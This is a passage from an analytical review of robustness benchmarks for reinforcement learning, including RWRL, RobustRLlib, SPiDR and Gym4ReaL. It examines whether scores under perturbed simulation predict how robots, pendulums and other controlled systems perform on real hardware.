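| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 scored best in the worst case and domain randomisation scored best on average, as their objectives would suggest. The worst-case scores varied so much between runs that many of the differences are uncertain. NR-MDP, which trains against an opponent that interferes with the agent's actions, scored below the ordinary algorithm on both measures, evidently because this training did not prepare it for changed masses and friction.

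The ranges are wide, and the one for the hopper's torso mass, 0.1 to 3.0, excludes the normal value of 3.53. TD3 is therefore never tested at the mass it trained on.

Robust-Gymnasium covers many more situations, with over 60 tasks from eleven existing collections, including tasks with robot hands, kitchens and teams of cooperating agents. Disturbances can affect the observation, the reward, the action or the environment. They can be random or deliberate, and researchers can apply them during training or only during testing. In one option, a language model serves as the adversary, receiving the current observation and reward and returning a slightly altered observation.

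Gu and colleagues tested standard, robust and safety-constrained algorithms on a selection of these tasks:

| Algorithm | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC (standard) | Noise on observations or actions | Return fell as noise increased |
| OMPO (robust) | Changing gravity and wind, or changing body shape | Return fell significantly |
| ATLA and DBC (robust) | Objects whose features vary together, such as position and colour | Less stable than RSC |
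| RSC (robust) | The same objects | Stable throughout training |
| CRPO (safety-constrained) | Noise on actions or on the cost signal | Performance fell quickly |
| PCRPO (safety-constrained) | The same noise | Held up, and sometimes improved |

PPO's performance dropped especially sharply when it was trained without noise and tested with it. Disturbances from the language model reduced PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range. In a team of agents, disturbing only some members reduced performance less than disturbing all of them.

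Gu and colleagues published these losses as learning curves and gave almost no figures for them, so readers can rank the algorithms but can't tell how much performance a robust method loses. The single-agent experiments used only three seeds. The favourable results for RSC and PCRPO also need some caution, because both methods share authors with the benchmark, and the door and lifting tasks contain the misleading correlations that RSC is designed to ignore. ATLA, which trains against false readings, had no such advantage on those tasks. PCRPO also lost reward when the researchers added stronger noise to a walker's observations.

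### A common test for 20 algorithms

By Chen and colleagues' count, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium had each tested four robust algorithms, and the RWRL suite none. Their own library, RobustRLlib, contains 17, along with six standard algorithms for comparison. Its 273 test conditions fall into three groups:

| Group | Conditions | Algorithms | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 220 | 20 | One change at a time, on six online and six offline tasks |
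| Single disturbances | 44 | 16 | Observations, actions, physics or timing, on the hopper |
| Combinations and their parts | 9 | 2 | Several disturbances, on the hopper and a robot arm |

With few exceptions, the researchers trained each algorithm on the normal task with five seeds. They then froze the policy and ran it for 20 episodes in every condition. The RWRL agents, by contrast, had trained with the perturbations on. Scores run from 0, roughly the level of random actions, to 100, the level of an expert or well-trained policy.

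In the main comparison, the robust methods averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest of four perturbation levels and 5.1 points more at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the perturbations grew. On the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

The 220 conditions cover altered physics, wind and some deliberate interference with actions. None involves a noisy sensor or a delay, so the two gaps don't measure how robust methods handle those faults. On the three bodies, the mildest level is at the edge of DR-SAC's training range and the other three are outside it. DR-SAC has to extrapolate at those three levels, which may explain part of the narrowing.

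A robust method can also score well because it builds on a good ordinary algorithm. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with its own base algorithm wherever they had tested one:

| Type of method | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over its own base | Methods in second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Online, training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
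| Offline, learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Offline, added data | 7.6 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3 |

The three methods that generate possible futures outperform the standard algorithms by 9.8 points, but all three build on IQL, an offline algorithm that avoids estimating values for actions missing from the log. They outperform IQL itself by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 4.9, which includes zero. Online methods have clearer gains. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed log may contain too little experience of the tested changes, and that the caution offline methods need may limit their gains.

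Even the online gains may be partly due to longer training. ATLA and its extension ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, following their inventors' settings, while PPO, the algorithm they build on, trained for two million. The researchers point out that the original ATLA study made the same comparison, but ATLA and ATLA-SA still had the advantage of more training.

### Does a method do best at what it targets?

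Chen and colleagues conclude from the 44 single-disturbance conditions that the disturbance a method is said to target does not reliably predict its strengths. Among the online methods, DR-SAC performed best under altered physics, its target, but also under delayed actions, which it had not been trained on. ATLA-SA performed best under disturbed observations, its target, and under disturbed actions.

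These results support a weaker version of the conclusion. Both leading methods came first on their stated target. Surprisingly, each also did best on a disturbance it was not designed for, and other methods with the same target did worse. An engineer could reasonably use the stated target to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to test the shortlisted methods.

ATLA-SA's lead is also hard to attribute to its adversary alone, because the method adds a penalty for choosing different actions in nearly identical states and an LSTM memory covering the last 100 steps. Memory helps against noisy readings even without an adversary, and this comparison doesn't separate its effect from the adversary's.

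Protection can also do more harm than the disturbance. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested defences that process each observation before it reaches a trained policy. They combined six agents, four attack settings (one of them no attack) and eight defence settings, for 192 configurations on a lunar-landing game and a motorway-driving simulation. The attacks calculate which small changes to the readings will most upset the policy. The table shows three results for SAC and one for DQN, where 1 is the score with neither attack nor defence:

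| Task and agent | Attack only | Attack and defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | Average of the last three readings |
| Landing, DQN | 0.79 | 0.55 | Rounding readings to 16 levels |
| Driving, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | Average of the last three readings |
| Driving, SAC | 1.00 | 0.17 | Replacing suspicious readings with older ones |

Averaging helped the lander but nearly halved the driving agent's score, even though the attack alone had not lowered it. The driving result contradicts Mohan and colleagues' summary, which describes averaging as consistently strong. One likely cause is that an average of three readings lags a moving vehicle by about one step, a delay the policy never trained with.

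### Two combinations

Chen and colleagues took the ranges for their combined tests from two published projects that trained robots in simulation before moving them to hardware. On the hopper they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso at intervals, added noise to the motor commands and delayed each action by one or two steps. On the arm, which pushes an object to a goal, they varied the physics, the time between decisions and the sensor noise, and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

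They tested the two methods they judged strongest, ATLA-SA online and RORL offline. RORL trains its policy and value estimates to change little when a reading changes slightly. Both methods fell below half of their normal score on both tasks, and each combination of disturbances lowered the score more than any one of them did alone. Of the individual disturbances, altered physics did the most damage on both tasks. The delay was second on the hopper, where it cut the score by about two-thirds, and the moved goal was second on the arm, where it cut the score by a quarter.

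The hopper's loss is striking because the delay was at most two steps, or 16 milliseconds. In 2020, D4PG and DMPO stayed close to their normal return with a three-step delay. The bodies differ, and a hopper's episode ends early if it falls, but the main reason for the different results is probably that the 2020 agents trained with the delay. If engineers know about a delay in advance, training with it may therefore help more than a general-purpose robust method.

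It is hard to tell from these tests whether disturbances make each other worse. On the hopper, delay alone cut the score to about a third and altered physics alone cut it to less than that, so the combination would fall below half even if the disturbances did not interact. Some of the arm's ranges are also extreme. The resistance in its joints varies from 0.02 to 1,800 times the normal value, and nobody has calculated how well any policy could do across that range.

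The nine conditions appear to be seven single types of disturbance and two combinations. If so, fewer than 1% of the benchmark's 273 conditions combine several types, and only two of its robust methods were tested on them. The library's methods have no published scores on the RWRL suite's combined settings, so it isn't known how they would compare with Sampled MuZero there.

### The same reward with different safety

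Chen and colleagues also tested five methods with three seeds in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel. In one task, a Franka robot arm opens a drawer while the cabinet, friction, motors or delay differ from those in training. Each episode allows a total cost of 20 for straining the arm's joint limits.

The policies trained with domain randomisation and SPiDR each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. The SPiDR policy stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, while the domain randomisation policy never did. A benchmark that measured only task success would score the two policies equally.

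The comparison puts domain randomisation at a disadvantage, though, because that version maximised reward without any constraint and so was not trained to protect the joints. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether domain randomisation is unsafe even with a constraint, by giving both methods the same budget.

Even with a constraint, domain randomisation limits only the average cost across the simulated machines, and the real one may cost more. SPiDR therefore raises the cost of steps whose outcome is uncertain. At each step it asks several simulators with different physics to predict the next state from the same state and action, and uses the cost

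c(s, a) + λ × (sum of the variances of the predicted values).

Suppose four simulators predict a joint speed of 2, 2, 6 and 6. The variance is 4, and multiplying it by λ = 0.075, the value in Chen and colleagues' tests, adds 0.3 to the step's cost. If all four predict a speed of 4, nothing is added. The policy learns to keep its total cost, including these additions, within the limit, so it avoids movements whose results depend heavily on the unknown physics.

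As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe on the real machine if the penalty is at least as large as the error caused by the gap between simulator and machine. Checking this condition requires data from the machine. Disagreement among the simulators serves as a substitute, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

In simulated tests, SPiDR met the safety limits on all six tasks, including several from the RWRL suite, while ordinary training and domain randomisation did not. RAMU, which generates alternative outcomes for each recorded step, performed about as well as SPiDR on the RWRL tasks. On a race-car task whose training simulator left out some of the test simulator's physics, only SPiDR stayed within the safety limits. On the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators per step, eight were enough to keep SPiDR within the limits and added little to the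 training time.

The researchers also ran the policies on real robots without further training. On a small remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, SPiDR stayed within its limits. Domain randomisation exceeded them by a wide margin, although it had met them in simulation. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. On the quadruped, it completed every trial without a fall. RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though it ran with its default settings and might have done better with tuning. With five trials on the car and ten on the quadruped, these results cover few situations, but they are stronger evidence than any score in RobustRLlib, which tests only in simulation.

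Reward and safety again diverged in Chen and colleagues' second Isaac Lab task, walking with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. SPiDR had the best survival rate under these delays, but it had trained with varied physics, while PPO and RAMU had trained only on the normal robot.

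### Blurred images and altered gravity

RobustRLlib's last experiment tests π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then changed eight factors one at a time. The model kept 95% of its normal performance at the largest change in gravity, but only 33% at the strongest image blur.

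The size of the change to the image does not explain the loss in performance. The strongest blur altered the image by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. Blur removes the edges that show where the battery and its slot are, which may be why it does more harm.

This experiment measures one model's weak points and doesn't test a method built for robustness. Its score measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, so 0.33 doesn't mean that the robot inserts the battery in a third of attempts.

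The ranking of the eight factors also depends on how strongly the researchers varied each one, since there is no common scale for gravity and blur. Two factors can be compared with logs from the physical robot, where the delay was 83 milliseconds and the command noise was 0.020 radians. Both values are at the second-mildest of the four levels, so the two most severe levels exceed what the researchers measured on that robot.

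## Whether success on a perturbed simulation predicts success in deployment

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues believe that an approach that meets their nine challenges would be readily deployable on a large number of real problems. They make a milder claim about the combined benchmark, that a learner able to handle it would be a good candidate for many real systems. Going from a high score to a working deployment requires four premises:

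1. The listed difficulties are what keeps reinforcement learning out of real systems.
2. Each wrapper reproduces the difficulty it stands for.
3. The perturbations are about as strong as those on real machines and occur in similar combinations.
4. An agent that beats another on the suite also beats it on hardware.

### Do these difficulties block deployment?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues support their list of nine challenges with three example applications: a robot arm, a medical assistant and a recommender system. Each faces seven of the nine. This shows that the challenges are common, but not that meeting them would be enough for successful deployment. The researchers also name obstacles they left off the list, such as the lack of simple tools for non-specialists and the difficulty of recognising which problems suit reinforcement learning.

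Walking robots are a useful test of this premise because learned controllers already work on them. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), techniques that narrow the gap between simulator and hardware were key to this success. Engineers measured how the robot's actuators respond and built that into the simulator, and policies then worked on the robot without further training. This suggests that a mismatch in dynamics, which is on the 2020 list, was an obstacle. But engineers removed much of the mismatch by improving the simulator, whereas a perturbed benchmark measures only improvements to the agent.

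The suite also does not test explainability. A plant's operators could refuse to use an agent with a perfect score because nobody can explain its mistakes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list explainability as a need for the medical assistant and the recommender system but not for the robot arm, so the omission matters least for the kind of machine that the suite simulates.

The combined benchmark omits more, covering only four of the nine challenges: delays, extra dimensions, hidden or changing conditions, and slow computation. It leaves out safety constraints, competing objectives and learning from logs, and it does not limit how much an agent can practice. Even if the nine challenges were the only obstacles to deployment, a high combined score would show only that an agent had overcome four of them.

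### Do the wrappers behave like real faults?

The suite's Gaussian noise is white, meaning the error at each step is independent of the one before. Real errors often persist, as when a sensor warms up and reads slightly high for several minutes. Averaging 100 readings of a fixed quantity reduces white noise to 10% of its original size, but only to 56% if each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one. An agent that relies on averaging could therefore do well on the suite but badly with a real sensor whose errors are the same size.

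Sensor faults in the suite are also independent of each other, while sensors on a real machine may share a cable or a power supply. At the Medium level with one type of fault, each of a walker's 18 inputs fails 20% of the time. All 18 work at once only 2% of the time, and all 18 fail at once about once in four trillion steps. If they shared one cable that failed 20% of the time, they would all fail together that often and all work the rest of the time. The suite therefore gives the agent a full set of readings much less often than the shared cable would, but it almost always leaves a few good readings, so the agent never learns to handle losing all its sensors at once.

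Delays in the RWRL suite are a fixed whole number of steps, but real delays vary. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which cameras tracked a cube handled by a three-fingered robot. One team found that the position estimates were noisy and sometimes very late, so its controller checked the delay and confidence value of each new estimate and kept the old one if the new one looked unreliable. An agent on the RWRL suite receives neither the delay nor a confidence value, so in this respect the suite is harder than the real robot.

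Dulac-Arnold and colleagues have a good reply to all of these objections. They say that the suite reproduces the difficulties of complex systems in a simplified form so that researchers can study them methodically. Nobody can set a physical robot's delay to zero to measure how much the delay reduces return, but on the suite this takes one setting. Sweeps of such settings showed, for example, that reward delays do far less harm than action delays. This justifies using the suite to study causes, but it doesn't show that the effects would be the same size on a real machine. Since the code is open, researchers could also add persistent noise, shared faults and varying delays while keeping the settings adjustable.

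### Are the perturbations as strong as real ones?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues based the strengths in the combined benchmark on their agents' scores, not on measurements of machines.

In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on varied simulators. The real robot then walked on snow, sand and stairs. The table compares two of their training ranges with those of the RWRL quadruped, at 50 decisions a second.

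| | Go2 training | RWRL Easy | RWRL Medium | RWRL Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay | 0–20 ms | 120 ms | 240 ms | 360 ms |
| Change to the legs | Mass within 10% of normal | Shins up to 1.2 times normal length | Up to 3.2 times | Up to 5.6 times |

Even the benchmark's Easy delay is six times the longest delay in the Go2's training. Wu and colleagues chose their training ranges rather than measuring them, and their policy may tolerate longer delays than it trained on. Still, their robot worked outdoors without training on delays as long as the benchmark's.

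A benchmark can't separate good agents from bad ones if its perturbations are so weak that every agent handles them easily. Also, no single strength is realistic for all systems. RobustRLlib reports a measured delay of 83 milliseconds on a robot, while a recommender system may wait weeks to learn whether a user liked a suggestion. The single-perturbation sweeps handle this variation well, because the owner of a machine can look up the return at that machine's actual delay. The combined settings change ten things at once, so their scores can't be used this way.

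Some evidence suggests that the relative strength of perturbations affects whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action policies in three simulators and on a real robot arm. The researchers changed the images, the table layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. They measured how well the simulated and real rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

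| Where the policies ran | Most harmful change | Average rank correlation with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot | New objects | – |
| REALM | New objects | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | New layout | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | New layout (new objects not tested) | 0.40 |

The simulator in which policies failed for the same reasons as on the real robot also ranked them most accurately. But three simulators are too few to prove a rule, and they also differ in graphics and physics. With only five policies, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. None of the changes was a delay or a sensor fault. If the same pattern holds for those, choosing perturbation strengths by the agents' scores could distort the suite's rankings by favoring agents that handle the most exaggerated perturbation well.

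### Simulating the application itself

Another way to make a benchmark realistic is to start with an application instead of a toy task. NeoRL-2 does this for offline learning, and Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, do it for agents that learn by interacting. They point out that suites like RWRL use artificial environments to imitate some of the challenges of real tasks but don't address real problems directly. Gym4ReaL has six environments:

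| Environment | What the agent decides |
|---|---|
| DamEnv | How much water to release from a reservoir |
| ElevatorEnv | Whether a lift goes up, goes down or opens its doors as people leave an office building |
| MicrogridEnv | How much of a local power network's surplus or shortfall its battery handles |
| RoboFeederEnv | Which small object a robot arm picks up next, and where to grip it |
| TradingEnv | How to trade on the foreign exchange market |
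| WDSEnv | How to run a town's water network so that supply keeps up with demand |

In the dam task, the agent receives the water level, a moving average of past demand and the time of year each day, and chooses how much water to release. It earns reward for meeting demand and for avoiding both overflow and shortage, with small penalties for releasing more than people need or more than is physically possible. Salaorni and colleagues trained a standard implementation of PPO and tested it on 13 one-year episodes. PPO had a higher average return than four rule-based controllers, with little variation between episodes, and was much better at preventing overflow.

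The rules were weak baselines because none of them took the water level into account. One released a random amount, one always released the middle amount, one always released the maximum and one followed recent demand. Suppose people use 50 units a day and heavy rain adds 80 a day. The rule that follows demand releases about 50, so the level rises by about 30 a day until the reservoir overflows. PPO receives the water level as an input, so it can release more as the level rises. The suite includes records of human operators' decisions, which would have been harder to beat, but the published comparison doesn't use them as a baseline.

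In the microgrid task, the agent chooses what share of any surplus power to store in the battery and sells the rest. In a shortfall, it chooses what share of the missing power to take from the battery and buys the rest. For example, if the surplus is 10 kilowatt-hours and the agent chooses 0.7, it stores 7 and sells 3. The agent maximises its trading profit minus the cost of wear on the battery. The simulation uses real data and a detailed model of the battery.

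PPO earned the highest average profit over 28 test episodes, beating a random rule and three fixed rules: always use the market, always use the battery first, or split evenly between them. PPO receives current prices as input, so it can store energy when the price is low and sell when it is high. But its profit varied a lot between episodes, and Salaorni and colleagues conclude that more consistent algorithms are needed.

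That variance is hard to interpret because the episodes differ. If PPO earns 100 in one episode and 20 in another while a rule earns 80 and 0, PPO's profit varies widely but is 20 higher than the rule's both times. Before replacing a controller, an owner would want to know the difference in each episode, and especially how often PPO does worse.

### Are the perturbed toy tasks too pessimistic?

Ordinary agents look much weaker in one design than in the other. D4PG lost 44% of its return on cart-pole at the Easy level and 87% at Hard, while PPO, a standard algorithm since 2017, beat the existing rules on a simulated dam. These results are compatible, partly because the tasks are difficult in different ways. Salaorni and colleagues classify only one of their six environments, the currency market, as partially observable or non-stationary. The dam and microgrid results therefore do not show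 that PPO could cope with failing sensors or worn machinery.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also compare an agent with its own score on a clean task, whereas the owner of a system compares it with the controller already in use. D4PG scores 482 on the Easy cart-pole, well below its normal return of 860, but it would still be an improvement if a conventional controller scored 300 under the same delays and noise. They published no conventional controller's score for any of the perturbed tasks, so the losses in the combined benchmark show how hard the perturbations are for an agent but not whether anyone should deploy it.

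A researcher who finds that PPO's profit varies too much on Gym4ReaL's microgrid task can't simply switch off the price swings or the battery wear to find the cause. Gym4ReaL's results also come from simulation, so they are not evidence that PPO could run a real dam.

### Robustness scores and a real double pendulum

No published study appears to have compared scores on the RWRL suite with results on a physical machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest available test, a competition in which teams had to swing up and balance a two-link pendulum, a harder task related to cart-pole swing-up. The main motor is at the joint between the links in one version, the acrobot, and at the fixed end in the other, the pendubot.

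The organisers first gave each controller a robustness score in simulation. They varied six things, each at increasing severity or in random patterns: errors in the physical model, noise in the measured speeds, noise in the motors, slow motor response, delay, and random pushes. The score is

1 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆)/6,

where each c is the share of swing-ups that failed under one of the six. The finalists then had ten attempts on the real pendulum while the motors added unexpected disturbances. The hardware score reflects speed, smoothness and energy use, and a failed attempt scores zero.

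| Controller | Acrobot: simulated robustness | Acrobot: hardware score | Acrobot: successes | Pendubot: simulated robustness | Pendubot: hardware score | Pendubot: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 0.36 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 0.34 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 10 of 10 |
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 7 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 2 of 10 |

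On the acrobot, the controller that was least robust in simulation ranked first on hardware. The rank correlation between the simulation robustness score and the hardware score is −0.4 for the acrobot and 0.2 for the pendubot.

The comparison is not a fair test of the simulation, because the policy that won was not the one that had scored 0.24 for robustness. MC-PILCO learns a model of the system from data, and its team retrained it for the hardware rounds on 30 to 40 seconds of data from the real pendulum. EvolSAC's team could not attend the final and did not adjust its controller to the equipment there.

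The simulated and real rankings agree better without MC-PILCO, but the simulated scores still did not predict a large difference in real performance. AR-EAPO and HistorySAC were almost equally robust on the simulated acrobot, scoring 0.73 and 0.75, but AR-EAPO succeeded eight times on the real acrobot and HistorySAC only once. HistorySAC did worse even though it had a memory of its last eleven velocity readings, which should help on a perturbed benchmark.

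MC-PILCO's win also supports part of the 2020 list. The first of its nine challenges is learning from very little data on the real system. Here that ability mattered more than robustness in simulation, but the combined benchmark doesn't measure it.

### A quadruped and a humanoid

Wu and colleagues report a much better match between simulated and real performance. Their test, RoboGauge, runs a trained policy in a second simulator on seven kinds of terrain, with changes to the robot's load, friction, motor delay and sensor noise. They then compared four methods on the real Go2. People pulled the robot sideways with a force of 80 to 100 newtons, and it climbed slippery stairs and a 30-centimetre obstacle.

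| Method | RoboGauge score | Pulls survived | Stair steps completed | Obstacle climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The simulated ranking matches the pulls exactly, but on the stairs two methods trade places. Most of this agreement comes from one method clearly beating the rest. The gaps among the other three are small, and one pull more or less would tie HIM and DreamWaQ. The same team designed the test and the winning method. Even so, the result is encouraging for perturbed simulation, because scores in the training simulator were a worse guide. The winning method did not always reach the hardest terrain there.

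In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) tried to predict which of 13 policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid would do best when the real robot stepped in place. All 13 were saved after training had levelled off. The reward from training correlated negatively with the real ranking. Testing the policies in a second simulator gave a correlation below 0.25. Adding an adversary trained to push the robot off balance made the predictions slightly worse than those from the undisturbed simulation.

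In another experiment, five policies walked on a real surface covered with foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator imitated the uneven surface by pushing on the ankles and feet. When Khor and Weng scored the policies with a reward that covered posture, joint movement and stability, the simulated and real rankings were identical. When they used only the stability terms, the correlation was −0.3. The policies and disturbances were the same both times, so the agreement between simulation and reality depended on what the score measured.

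Giving more weight to the worst moments in each simulated run improved the poor predictions, raising the correlation to as much as 0.55 for the 13 policies and 0.9 for the five. But the improvement depends on how far the weights are allowed to shift, and the paper gives no reliable way to choose this before seeing the hardware results.

Policies saved late in training are probably very similar, which makes them hard to rank. This may explain much of the difference between the humanoid and quadruped results. A perturbed simulation may be precise enough to show that one method is far better than another, but not to choose between two good ones, which engineers often have to do.

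### Offline learning on a real hand

In Gürtler and colleagues' competition, teams had to learn from logs how to make a three-fingered robot, TriFinger, push a cube to a target, or lift it and turn it to a given orientation. After qualifying in simulation, they received 16 to 20 hours of real data for each log and could test their policies on a group of seven robots.

The policies that produced the expert logs were trained in simulation, so their scores show how much performance dropped on hardware. The return for pushing barely changed, from 674 in simulation to 660 on the robots, but the return for lifting fell from 1,334 to 1,064. Dropping the cube during a lift usually undoes all the robot's progress, while a slip during a push leaves it on the floor near its target.

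On lifting, the team that did best in simulation reached 99% of the expert's return there but only 80% on the real robots. The eventual winner went from 95% to 90%. Teams could change their methods between the two stages, so these figures only suggest that the simulated ranking was unreliable.

When a log mixed expert and poor behaviour, the winning team simply trained a network to recognise the expert part and imitated only that. On the mixed lifting log, this method scored 923, compared with 437 for plain imitation and 851 for the policies that had produced the data. Of five standard offline algorithms tested on the same real data, critic-regularised regression (CRR) did best overall, as it had in the RWRL offline experiment. This agreement is weak evidence that results on the suite predict performance in deployment, though the researchers had tuned CRR's settings for lifting on a simulated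 version of the task.

### Results from robot arms

Studies of camera-guided arms have compared simulated and real scores more often. Most of them use ordinary simulations without delays or faults, but they show how much the agreement can vary. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, based on 752 real picking tasks. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found only 0.18 to 0.58 across nine models, with the worst losses on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as inserting tubes.

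Even when a simulation ranks policies correctly, they can perform much worse in deployment. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, but each succeeded 9 to 31 percentage points less often on the real arm. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The researchers attribute most of the failures on such tasks to the real bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easy to knock out of place.

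*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that agreement between a simulator and reality holds only for the policies and conditions for which someone has measured it, and that engineers must check it again when either changes. Researchers could run such a check for the RWRL suite with little equipment, because a physical cart-pole for the swing-up task is easy to build. They could train ten or more different agents, rank them on the clean simulation, the perturbed simulation and the physical cart-pole, and see which simulated ranking is closer to the physical one. If the perturbed ranking were no closer, the added difficulties would still be useful for studying agents, but not for choosing which one to deploy.

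## Whether the suites changed research practice

A benchmark can improve research by changing what people test, even if its scores don't predict performance in deployment. If every paper on a new control algorithm reported scores with and without a six-step delay, engineers could rule out some algorithms before building anything. Of the suites covered here, the RWRL suite is the most likely to have had such an effect, because the main later ones date only from 2025 and 2026.

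Researchers can respond to a benchmark in four ways, and each leaves different evidence:

| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| They cite it | References in later papers |
| They run it in full | Published scores on all 12 combined tasks |
| They reuse a part of it | Results that use only its constraints, its logs or its altered physics |
| They change what they report by default | Scores under perturbation even in papers that aren't about robustness |

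### Citations

A citation shows only that someone knows of a suite. Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 RWRL paper as a related benchmark but publish no scores on its combined settings. They present latency as an addition to what earlier robustness benchmarks covered, although the RWRL suite had already offered delays for six years. *AlphaStar Unplugged* lists RWRL among offline benchmarks, but the 2019 workshop paper it cites for RWRL contains no data.

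Researchers also describe the suite in very different ways. Salaorni and colleagues mention partial observability, delayed rewards and non-stationarity, while Wendl and colleagues mention safety constraints and distribution shifts. The suite offers both delays and constraints, but a newcomer would not learn that from either description.

### Full runs and partial reuse

The combined benchmark attracted some competition at first. D4PG averaged 238 over the 12 tasks in March 2020. Later that year, *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* reported that self-tuning raised an agent's average from 195 to 295. In April 2021, Hubert and colleagues reached 482 with Sampled MuZero. The last two results came from DeepMind, which had helped build the suite, and David Silver co-wrote both papers.

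Sampled MuZero's scores still appear to be the best, although the benchmark remains unsolved. The agent averaged only 166 out of 1,000 on the four Hard tasks. The 2022 experiments with camera images by Rajeswar and colleagues seem to be the closest anyone has come to running the full benchmark again.

Researchers who study safe learning have used the suite for longer, mostly for its constraints. *COptiDICE* (2022), for example, introduces a method for learning from logs under a cost limit. The suite has both constraints and public logs, but the paper notes that no standard dataset existed for constrained offline learning, so its data came from new constrained DMPO agents. A naive version of the method often exceeded the limit because it misjudged the policy's cost from the log. The full version exceeded the limit less and earned much more reward than behaviour cloning.

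The table lists published uses of the suite since the original baselines. There may be others.

| Year | Work | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* | All combined tasks |
| 2020 | Calian and colleagues | Constraints |
| 2020 | Mankowitz and colleagues | Constraints and altered physics |
| 2021 | Hubert and colleagues | All combined tasks |
| 2022 | Rajeswar and colleagues | Adapted combined settings |
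| 2022 | *COptiDICE* | Constraints |
| 2023 | Queeney and Benosman | Constraints and altered physics |
| 2023 | Queeney and colleagues | Constraints and altered physics |
| 2025 | As and colleagues | Constraints and altered physics |
| 2026 | Wendl and colleagues | Constraints and altered physics |

Seven of these ten papers use the constraints, and only two run the combined benchmark as published. Several of the seven share authors, so they don't represent independent decisions to adopt the suite. Calian and Mankowitz co-wrote both 2020 papers on constraints, Queeney led both 2023 papers, and the two most recent papers share a co-author, As.

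Part of the suite has become a small convention in this field. Wendl and colleagues use what they call its standard constraints: joint angles for the humanoid, joint speeds for the walker and track position for cart-pole. They vary the robots' physics much as Queeney and Benosman did. New methods can therefore be compared with earlier ones, which is no longer possible with the combined benchmark.

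### What researchers report by default

Even in safe learning, some papers use Safety Gymnasium instead of the RWRL suite: *CSPO* (2026), *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In Safety Gymnasium's tasks, simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit or reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. *CSPO* uses nine of these tasks and takes the algorithms it compares against from OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning methods, so the comparison required little new code. Three papers are too few to establish what the whole field does, but they show that researchers can publish on safe learning without using the RWRL constraints.

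Research on offline learning offers a more direct test, because one collection contained both perturbed and unperturbed logs. Google DeepMind (2020) included the RWRL tasks in that collection, *RL Unplugged*, as examples that were still challenging for strong online algorithms. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) cites real systems such as robots as an important reason to study offline learning, but it tests offline learning on the collection's ordinary Control Suite logs. It also advises researchers to reproduce a dataset's baseline scores before trying to improve on them. That was hard to do for the RWRL logs, because *RL Unplugged* provided no baselines for them.

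Papers on general control algorithms also still report scores on unperturbed tasks, including the two 2026 papers mentioned earlier, on control from images and on search. None of this suggests that the suite changed which tasks researchers use by default.

### What roboticists were already doing

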